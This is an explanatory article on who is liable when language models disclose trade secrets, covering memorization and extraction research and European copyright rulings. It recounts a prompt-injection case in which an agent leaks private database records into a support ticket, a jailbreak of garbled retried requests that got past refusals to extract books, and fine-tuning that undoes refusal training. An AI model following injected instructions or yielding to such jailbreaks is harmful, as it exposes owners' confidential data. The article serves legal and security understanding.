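# Who is liable when a language model discloses confidential or secret information

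## How does a language model come to disclose a secret, and who is involved?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are services built on such models. These services sometimes give a user information that someone else had a legal right to keep secret. It may be a trade secret, meaning information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It may also be classified information, which a government has restricted on national security grounds. A model can also produce a false and damaging statement about a person. The parties involved are the company that trained the model, the company that offers the service (often the same one) and the person who typed the question. Which of them is liable for the harm is largely an open question. *How public LLMs are reshaping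 trade secret law* (Elman, 2026) calls the challenges for that field "largely unresolved".

### Weights, training and context

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, which gives a different result for the same input if the 2 and the 5 are changed to 4 and 7. The weights start out random. During training, a computer works through text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). It compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After training on enough text, the model can write fluently by predicting one token after another. It will also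 probably continue "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". In the same way, training can make the third line of a confidential recipe the most likely continuation of the first two.

Training often happens in stages, which different companies may carry out. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or do one kind of work. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and that Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep their main models on cloud services and let other companies' software exchange text with them through a programming interface, or API.

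Users almost always reach a language model through a larger system, which assembles the context, meaning everything the model is given at the time of use. The context includes the conversation so far, any files the user uploads, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually cannot see. It may also include documents the system has just looked up, a technique called retrieval. For example, when asked which show won the 2024 Emmy for best drama, the assistant Claude can write a search query. The system runs the query and adds the full text of the top results to the context, and the model answers from them. Adding material to the context does not change the model's weights. A company can remove a document from a retrieval system by deleting the file, but it has no comparably simple way to remove one from the weights.

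Many systems also have filters that check prompts or answers. These filters help, but users get past them, sometimes without meaning to.

### Three routes of disclosure

A secret can come from the weights, from the context, or from the records a provider keeps of what its users type.

A model can output text from its weights only if it memorized that text in training, before any user typed a prompt. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a piece of training data as memorized when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. The paper uses "extraction" for deliberately getting memorized text out by prompting, and "regurgitation" when the copy appears whatever the user intended. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) uses "extraction"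 more broadly, for any reproduction of memorized text in an output. The broader use is convenient, but a court may well care whether the user was trying to get the text.

A match between an output and a secret document does not by itself prove that the model memorized the document. The model may be repeating text from the prompt, or a short phrase may match by chance. According to Cooper, researchers usually want a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call it extraction. That standard suits novels and newspaper articles better than industrial secrets, because the valuable part of a manufacturing process may be one temperature and one mixing ratio, which a model could plausibly produce from general chemistry. Memorization is easier to show for a long random password, which a model would almost never produce by chance.

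*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, reports that memorization is more likely when text is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that the danger from ordinary web text is overrated, particularly for text that occurred fewer than four times in training. They worry more about fine-tuning, where a model trains repeatedly on a small and often private collection. Yet at least some secrets are repeated in web text. Mireshghallah and Li also report that a single 2024 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that developers train on, contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page.

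A model can disclose information from its context without having memorized it. If a company connects an assistant to its files without limiting who can see what, the assistant may answer a junior employee's question with a passage from a document meant for the board. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which an AI agent, a model that can take actions through other software, had full access to a company's database. A malicious user tricked the agent into reading private records and writing them into a support ticket, where the user could see them. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model will process.

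When a user types a secret into a chatbot, the disclosure may be complete before the model responds, because the provider now has the text. Google warns in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that human reviewers see some of the data, and asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the conversation. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and that it does not train on business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined six large American developers' policies as of May 2025 and found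 that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. In a proposed class action filed in September 2026, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two ChatGPT users make the as yet unproven allegation that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

Typing secrets into an AI tool is probably the most common of the three routes. Justin Pierce and Brandon Phemester, a lawyer and a patent agent, argue this in Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door When Data Is Fed to AI* (2026). They cite workforce surveys in which about four in ten employees reported entering sensitive work information into AI tools without permission. That figure is a rough guide at best, because it relies on self-reports and their firm advises companies on this risk. The owner can be harmed even if no competitor ever sees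 the text. Vinti and Choy (2026) warn in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk* that a company can lose trade secret protection through inputs and uploads to outside AI services. If the provider trains on the chat, a later model may also memorize the secret.

Models also invent information, because the most likely next words may not be true. Google warns in the same notice that Gemini can "hallucinate and present inaccurate information as factual". An assistant that makes up a formula and attributes it to a paint company has not disclosed a secret, but one that makes up a criminal conviction for a real person may have defamed that person. A reader who lacks the original document often cannot tell a genuine leak from a plausible fabrication, and one answer can contain both. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) stresses that no human is directly involved in producing the answer and that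 no one can know in advance what it will be. Legal rules that depend on what a speaker knew or intended are therefore hard to apply.

### An invented example: the process sheet

In this invented example, a coatings maker has a two-page process sheet for an anti-corrosion coating that lists the additives, their proportions, and the oven temperatures and times. The company marks the sheet "confidential" and gives it to a contractor who has signed a nondisclosure agreement and is writing control software for the ovens. In January the contractor accidentally uploads a folder containing code and the process sheet to a public repository. Other programmers copy the folder into their own repositories.

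In February a developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the original and a dozen copies. That summer the developer trains a model on them, and the model memorizes the sheet. The next January a software firm launches an assistant for industrial engineers, built on the model through the developer's API. In April an engineer at a rival manufacturer asks the assistant how to cure this type of coating. The answer contains half the sheet, including the coatings maker's name and the word "confidential". The engineer asks for the rest, gets it, and passes the figures to the production team, which uses them in a trial batch. In June the coatings maker finds out and writes to the developer, the software firm and the rival.

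| Party | Role | What it knew, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Coatings maker | Owner of the secret | Knew the sheet was valuable and confidential throughout; learned of the leak in June of the second year |
| Contractor | Person who first leaked it | Knew the sheet was confidential; found the mistake in March of the first year, deleted the folder and told nobody |
| Developer | Trained the model | Knew that its crawler collected public code in bulk; no employee read the sheet before the June letter arrived |
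| Software firm | Deployer | Never had the sheet in its own files or system prompt; learned of it from the June letter |
| Rival's engineer | User | Had no reason for suspicion when asking the first question; had every reason when asking the second |
| Rival manufacturer | Recipient of the output | The production team did not know where the figures came from; management learned in June |

Slips like the contractor's are common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar credentials in code that people published on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, during 2025. GitGuardian's business is finding such leaks, and the count covers credentials rather than process sheets, but it gives some idea of how often private material ends up in public code. A developer can also acquire a stranger's secret by buying or downloading a dataset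 that somebody else compiled.

### Kinds of liability

The "what it knew" column matters because much of the relevant law is fault-based, meaning the injured party has to show that the defendant acted wrongfully, either on purpose or by ignoring what it should have realized. Strict liability does not require this. For example, the manufacturer of a defective product may have to compensate an injured customer no matter how careful it was.

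Trade secret law is mostly fault-based. It prohibits misappropriation, which means wrongfully acquiring, using or disclosing a secret. Acquisition is wrongful if it involves improper means, such as theft, deception or persuading someone to break a duty of confidence. A party that acquired a secret innocently may still become liable for what it does after it has notice, meaning that someone has told it, or it should realize, that it holds another's secret. In the example, the June letter gives the developer and the software firm notice, if they did not have it already.

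The law firm Troutman (2026) describes the developer's position differently, warning that a developer whose training data contains someone else's confidential information faces a misappropriation claim "regardless of intent". A June 2026 ruling suggests this is too strong. A California federal judge dismissed a trade secret suit by the AI company xAI against OpenAI because, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. That dispute was about former xAI employees rather than training data, so it does not settle the question for developers, but it shows that a trade secret claim can fail when the plaintiff does not plausibly allege knowledge.

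Liability can also be direct, for a party's own wrongful act, or secondary, for someone else's. Employers are commonly liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, so the rival manufacturer may be liable for its engineer's second question even though management didn't know about it. A company that knowingly helps a customer commit a wrong is sometimes liable too, which is one reason a deployer should take a warning letter seriously.

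One leak can make several of these parties liable at once because each did something different. The contractor broke a contract by disclosing the sheet, the engineer acquired it, and the rival manufacturer used it. The contractor's mistake does not excuse the engineer. When several wrongdoers contribute to the same loss, courts can often order any one of them to pay all of it and leave them to divide the amount among themselves, though the owner recovers the loss only once. The developer and deployer may have agreed in advance which of them pays.

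Which body of law applies depends on the kind of information. Trade secrets fall mainly under civil law, which protects the commercial value of secrecy and leaves it to the owner to sue. State secrets fall largely under criminal law because national security is at stake, and the government can prosecute. Defamation law is separate because it protects reputation against false statements. A leaked secret is harmful because it is true, and truth is generally a complete defence to defamation.

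## How much of its training text can be got out of a model?

Most of a model's training text will never come back out, because even large models memorize only part of what they train on. Yet researchers have recovered nearly complete novels from several models, including commercial ones. It is less clear whether secrets can be recovered in the same way, because a famous novel has many copies online, while a leaked confidential document may have only one.

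### What counts as memorization

Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, any method of getting the near-exact copy out of the model counts, not only ordinary prompting. A model may therefore have memorized the coatings maker's process sheet even if a filter stops every user from seeing it. It has not memorized the sheet if it has only learned what anti-corrosion coatings usually contain.

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote this definition with copyright in mind, and it fits trade secrets imperfectly. A model that explained the whole of a secret process in different words would reveal the secret, but a test for near-exact copies would miss the disclosure. The experiments below may therefore understate some of the risk to trade secrets.

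The technical term "memorization" can mislead. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, regret that it brings to mind a student preparing for an exam.

Extraction is the usual evidence of memorization. If a long and distinctive passage comes out of a model, it was almost certainly encoded in the weights. Failure to extract a passage does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it, because the researcher may have used the wrong prompt.

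### The probability of a passage

When a model writes, it normally draws each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. The probability that it produces a particular passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens before it:

P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.61. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.005. Ordinary unseen prose contains many words that nobody could predict with close to 90% confidence, so a model has almost no chance of writing 50 tokens of it exactly. A long match is therefore good evidence of memorization.

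In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Older versions of the test took the most likely token at each step and recorded only whether the output matched. Newer versions calculate the probability that the model will produce the correct continuation. With an open-weight model, this takes one pass of the text through the model, without repeated sampling.

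The two versions can give different results. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, in which Meta's Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of one passage with a probability of 0.143, or about once in seven tries. The older test misses this because the most likely continuation differs slightly from the book. Counting two close variants as well raises the probability of a near-exact copy to at least 0.36. A near-exact copy of a novel is nearly as good as an exact one, but the value of a near-exact process sheet depends on which token is wrong, since a changed "the" is harmless and a changed temperature may ruin the batch.

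A low probability per try can still add up. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage each time someone enters its opening words, 693 attempts give an even chance of seeing the passage at least once, and about 4,600 give a 99% chance. Few people would try that many times, but if a million users of a popular service each sent those words once, about 1,000 would receive the passage.

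Someone who gets one correct answer in 1,000 attempts also gets 999 wrong ones. A researcher can pick out the correct one by comparing it with the book, but a rival looking for a secret recipe has nothing to compare it with. This gives secrets some protection, but less in open-weight models, where a user can search systematically for the most likely continuations instead of sampling them at random. Such a search often finds a near-exact copy in one try, even when random sampling would need about 1,000.

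Half of a two-page process sheet might be 250 words, or about 330 tokens. At an average probability of 0.99 per token, the model would write all of it exactly only about 4% of the time. For an even chance, the average would have to be about 0.998. An assistant that readily recites half a sheet, as in the invented example, is therefore running on a model that has memorized the sheet very strongly.

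### Books from open-weight models

Carlini and colleagues established most of the basic facts between 2019 and 2023. They recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They later showed that larger models memorize more, that text is memorized more when it is repeated in the training data, and that a longer prompt from the original text recovers more of what was memorized. This work mostly measured averages over a whole training set, so it provides little information about any particular document.

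*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text could be extracted from individual books. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.001.

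Most models had memorized very little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, although on average it had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. The table shows how much of each book lies in passages that the model would produce at least 1%, 10% or 50% of the time. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

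| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

These percentages are for short passages, with the model given the real text that came before each one. To test whether it would reproduce the whole book, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output. With about 100 lines of standard code, they got a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case.

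They also checked for false positives by running the test on novels published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the 0.001 threshold. For one of these novels, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly one in 10 quadrillion. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and the results are better read as a minimum.

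A developer can't rule out a leak by citing a low average, since an entire novel could be recovered even though the overall rate was 0.6%. An owner also can't assume that a document is recoverable just because it was in the training data, since *Sandman Slim* was in the training data but was not recoverable.

### Books from commercial services

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse some requests and may filter their output, and because outsiders can't see the token probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four such models on thirteen books, run in August and September 2025. The researchers gave the model a short opening from each book, asked it to continue and, if that worked, kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

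Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers got round these refusals with a simple jailbreak, submitting many slightly garbled versions of the request until one succeeded. The results for the first Harry Potter book were as follows.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
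| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so chance can't explain these figures. They recovered no such passages from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and usually report the best run. GPT-4.1's score is low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals.

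Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Still, the results show that four leading developers were selling access to models that had memorized long stretches of text, and that two of the four models reproduced such text without a jailbreak. The models are from 2025, so the results don't show how well newer safeguards work.

When a model stopped reproducing a book's text, it often continued with invented sentences that had the right characters, themes and bits of plot. GPT-4.1 wrote a plausible scene from *A Game of Thrones* that contained no extracted text. A model that stopped reproducing a secret process sheet halfway through might likewise supply believable temperatures that nobody had used.

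### A dispute over fine-tuning

These experiments all began with some of the book's own words. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used plot summaries instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn summaries into full prose, and tested them on 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. In one version, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and then gave them summaries of passages by 32 other authors. The models reproduced text from those authors' books, including one unbroken passage of more than 460 words.

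Fine-tuning on novels by Virginia Woolf had a similar effect to fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books restores access to text that the model memorized in its original training.

Their main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argued in September 2026 that the method behind this figure is invalid, after people preparing copyright suits had asked about using the study as evidence. The measure counts every run of five or more words that matches any part of the book, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. Five words can easily match by accident. The summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model could have rebuilt some phrases from the prompt. In Cooper's example, a prompt mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk to the marsh,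 and a model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized anything.

Cooper also objected that the study did not report the lengths of the matches or how high the score would be by chance. The current version reports both. When Liu and colleagues compared a book with text the models had generated for unrelated books, the score averaged 11%. The average for the 51 books by authors other than Murakami was about 49%, so chance overlap explains only part of it. But 77% of the matched words in those 51 books were in runs of five to nine words. Only about 6% were in runs of 50 or more, the field's usual standard, which comes to roughly 3% of a typical book.

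The new control doesn't fully answer the point about the prompts, because its text came from summaries of other books. A better test would be to run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues do show that summaries sharing more words with the original did not lead to noticeably longer matches. This is some evidence against Cooper's explanation, at least for the longest passages.

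Cooper seems right that the 85–90% figure should not be used to measure how much of a book someone could obtain. The matches are scattered through a great deal of other text, and a person would need a copy of the book both to write the summaries and to find the matches. Cooper also estimates that the GPT-4o tests alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book. But Cooper accepts that the long passages are genuine, and some books yielded a lot of them. Passages of 50 words or more from GPT-4o covered 69% of *Coraline*.

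The disputed figure does not affect the wider finding that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it otherwise wouldn't. Cooper accepts this finding and cites earlier work that used fine-tuning to recover *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 405B at three stages. The original model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. Meta's version trained to follow instructions reproduced little of the same books, but after fine-tuning on Murakami, the model again reproduced much of the text.

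A chatbot's refusal to recite a document is therefore weak evidence that the document isn't in the weights. A software firm that fine-tunes a model on its own manuals might unintentionally undo restraints that the developer had put in place. These studies didn't test whether that would make the model disclose someone else's technical documents, but it is a plausible risk.

### Do the results carry over to secrets?

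Famous books are close to the worst case for memorization, because they appear online in full, in excerpts and in many quotations. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it the models reproduced. The obscure books in Cooper and colleagues' study of open-weight models are a better guide to what happens to a leaked document. The models had memorized hardly any of the text of most of these books.

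Text that appears in only one training document can still be extracted. When Carlini and colleagues extracted text from GPT-2 in 2021, some of the strings each came from a single document. One was 87 characters long and appeared ten times in its document. The risk depends on how often the text occurs in training rather than how many places it leaked to, so a password pasted into every file of a single project may be at more risk than a memo on three websites.

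Model size also matters. Llama 3.1 8B memorized far less than the 70B version, which has nearly nine times as many weights. But models of similar size can differ greatly. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, against 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The developer's choices in training, such as whether to remove duplicates, probably explain much of the difference. This could matter in a lawsuit, because it means a developer has some control over how much its model memorizes.

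How easily a secret can be extracted also depends on its form. Passwords and access keys are short, so the model has fewer tokens to get right, but a small error makes them useless. A model will not guess a key of 20 random letters and digits by chance, since there are about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities. The experiments above tested prose rather than keys, so their rates should not be applied to credentials. Training text does contain working keys. The thousands that Mireshghallah and Li mention were found in a web archive, in a scan that the security company Truffle Security published in 2025.

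An ordinary business document that leaks once into a large web crawl probably can't be recovered by ordinary prompting. The risk is higher if people copy the document, if a large model trains on all the copies, or if a company fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small private collection. The process sheet in the invented example had a dozen copies besides the original, but it is still somewhat unlikely that the engineer would get half of it by asking a question in plain words. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o detailed summaries without fine-tuning it, it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row.

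### Does a match prove that the document was in the training data?

If a model completes a secret document word for word, the document's owner can usually infer that the developer trained on it. But Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found that a model can also do this with text that was not explicitly in its training data.

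Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. When they also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

In many cases, the training data still contained a nearly identical copy of the surviving text, which the exact search had missed because of a small difference. In others, the model could reproduce the text from shorter fragments, or the text followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen it. The test was also easier than usual, because the model had to produce only 25 tokens rather than 50.

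Near-identical copies are the main difficulty for a trade secret owner. If the coatings maker's wording also appears in a supplier's published manual, the model may have learned it there, and the information may not have been secret. Distinctive details help to rule this out. In the invented example, the output contained the company's name and the word "confidential", which a supplier's manual would not. A typing error found only in the original would be even better evidence.

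The best evidence of whether a model was trained on a document is the training data itself, if a court orders the developer to produce it. The search would have to cover fragments and altered copies as well as the exact document. A developer that deletes a document before training a new model would need to search just as widely before assuring the owner that the secret is gone.

The study also showed that a match can be manufactured. The researchers fine-tuned a model on data that, by the usual overlap test, did not contain a target text, and the model still completed the text exactly. In some cases the data included many short fragments of the text. If someone demonstrates a leak on a model that they or a third party fine-tuned, the other side should ask to see the fine-tuning data.

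### How an owner can test for a leak

The standard test for a leak requires the owner to type in part of the secret, and longer prompts work better. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But 800 tokens is about 600 words, which is more than the whole process sheet.

The owner of a secret can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers, so nobody else sees the text. It can also calculate the exact probability that the model assigns to the text. A commercial model runs on the provider's machines, so every test prompt gives the provider a piece of the secret, which the provider may store and, on some consumer plans, train on. Using a summary of the document in the prompt instead would reveal much the same information.

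The owner can reduce the exposure by prompting with only the least sensitive part, such as the title and first line, and checking whether the model supplies the rest. Ahmed and colleagues recovered most of *Harry Potter* from a prompt of about that length. If the model returns the confidential figures, the owner has strong evidence and has disclosed almost nothing. A failed attempt shows little, because a different or longer prompt might have worked.

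The same problem limits the research, because a researcher needs the original text to confirm a match, and companies do not hand over their secrets for publication. Published novels are easy to obtain and check, so most of the evidence is about them. Researchers still have little data on how often models disclose genuine trade secrets from their weights.

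## Do a model's weights contain the text it can reproduce?

Courts have considered this question in copyright cases, where songwriters and a photo agency argued that a model is an illegal copy of their work. These rulings are the best guide to how a court may treat a secret, but they conflict. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, contained none of Getty Images' photographs. One week later, the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs.

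Whether the weights contain the text affects when a wrong begins and who commits it. If they contain the coatings maker's process sheet, the developer has had a copy in its model since training, and anyone who receives the weights also gets a copy, even if no user ever asks about coatings. If they don't, the developer's only copy is in its training data, and the next event that matters for liability is the model's answer to the rival's engineer.

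Copyright protects wording, while trade secret law protects information, which a model can contain without containing any of the original sentences. So a ruling that a model contains a text would probably help the owner of a secret, but a ruling that it doesn't wouldn't necessarily hurt the owner's case.

### Song lyrics: the Munich rulings

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics that included Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA argued the models had memorized the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT stores no specific texts and generates its answers probabilistically, RTTNews reported.

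To settle the facts, the court first compared the lyrics, which were in the training data, with ChatGPT's answers. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I accepted that a match between a work and the answer to a simple prompt can prove memorization, so GEMA did not have to find the lyrics among the billions of weights.

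The court then applied German law's definition of a reproduction, which covers anything that fixes a work in physical form and lets people perceive it, even indirectly. The judges found that the weights fixed the lyrics and that a prompt made the lyrics perceptible. According to datenrecht.ch, it was enough that the texts were present in the model and could be reproduced from it. OpenAI's point about probabilities therefore failed as a matter of law, because the form in which the weights recorded the words made no difference to the court.

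OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. LG München I (2025) held that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not copies that end up in the model. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets this as allowing training as long as it doesn't lead to memorization. That condition would be hard to meet, because developers usually can't tell in advance which texts a model will memorize.

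The same chamber of the court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. The order of LG München I (2026) covers five musical works and the chorus of a sixth. Conventus Law lists four acts that the court prohibited:

- copying the works for training in the United States
- reproducing them in Germany through memorization in the model
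- communicating them to the public by offering the model
- reproducing and communicating them through the model's outputs

The second item extends the reasoning about lyrics to music. The court treated memorization as an infringement separate from the outputs, so on this view a model would still infringe even if its provider blocked every infringing song from the output. The court also applied US law to the American training and rejected Suno's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

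Both Munich rulings are first-instance judgments. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. According to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, the appeal was likely to focus on whether memorization counts as reproduction. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026. German procedure also allows the Suno judgment to be appealed to that court.

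### Photographs: Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty originally accused Stability AI of copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion and of generating infringing images. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* recounts that, by the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped both complaints. This left only the claim of secondary infringement, which in British copyright law includes importing or dealing in an "article" that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".

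Getty's argument relied on section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Under that provision, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty reasoned as follows:

1. Training Stable Diffusion involved copying Getty's photographs.
2. If Stability AI had done this in the UK, it would have infringed copyright.
3. The weights are what the training made.
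4. So the weights are an infringing copy, whether or not they contain any photograph.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, such as software on a cloud server, but rejected the conclusion, holding that an article is not an infringing copy of a work if it has never contained a copy of that work. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

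The Getty ruling conflicts less with the Munich ruling than it seems to, because Getty never tried to prove what GEMA proved. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It also seems to have been unable to show clearly memorized, nearly identical output (Grünecker, *AI and Copyright Law*). The judge in Getty's case therefore had no demonstrated copy in front of her, whereas the Munich judges had nine.

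In 2023 Carlini and colleagues recovered about 100 near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, after testing 350,000 of the images that appeared most often in its training data. The judge's description therefore can't be true of every image the model trained on, and is best read as a finding about Getty's photographs, based on Getty's evidence. The images recovered were a tiny fraction of those tested, and they don't show that the model memorized any Getty photograph.

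Still, part of the conflict is legal. The Munich court accepted that learned patterns can be a copy, while the High Court treated "patterns and features" as the opposite of a copy. A British court shown word-for-word output would have to choose between these approaches. It might well find a copy, because the 1988 Act defines copying to include storing a work electronically in any medium. An owner who sues in England over a leaked document would be wise to present output that matches the document and argue expressly that the weights store it.

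The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). She said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025). Hogan Lovells listed the appeal as pending in May 2026. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so Getty could win without proof that the weights contain a photograph. Such a win would help the owner of a secret very little, because the ruling would be about how Stability AI made the weights rather than what they contain.

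### The Advocate General's opinion

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's news articles and that the Gemini chatbot repeated them. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on November 3, 2026, which advises the judges but does not bind them.

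*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) has a section headed "The trained model in itself", which is part of its discussion of training. Szpunar advises the Court not to decide the training question because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles and because, in Szpunar's view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publisher's right covers. Szpunar discusses training anyway, for completeness, but warns that some of these views are provisional.

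The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives the overall result that the mining exception generally permits training. Neither the release nor Cornelißen's detailed summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) gives a separate conclusion on whether finished weights contain what they can reproduce. Cornelißen does report two limits on the exception. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical barriers, and they must respect a rightholder's machine-readable objection.

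This position favors developers more than the Munich court's does, but the two may be compatible, since a developer could have a right to train on a song and still infringe if the model memorizes it. The exception matters little to the owner of a secret, because it excuses copyright infringement and trade secret law has no equivalent.

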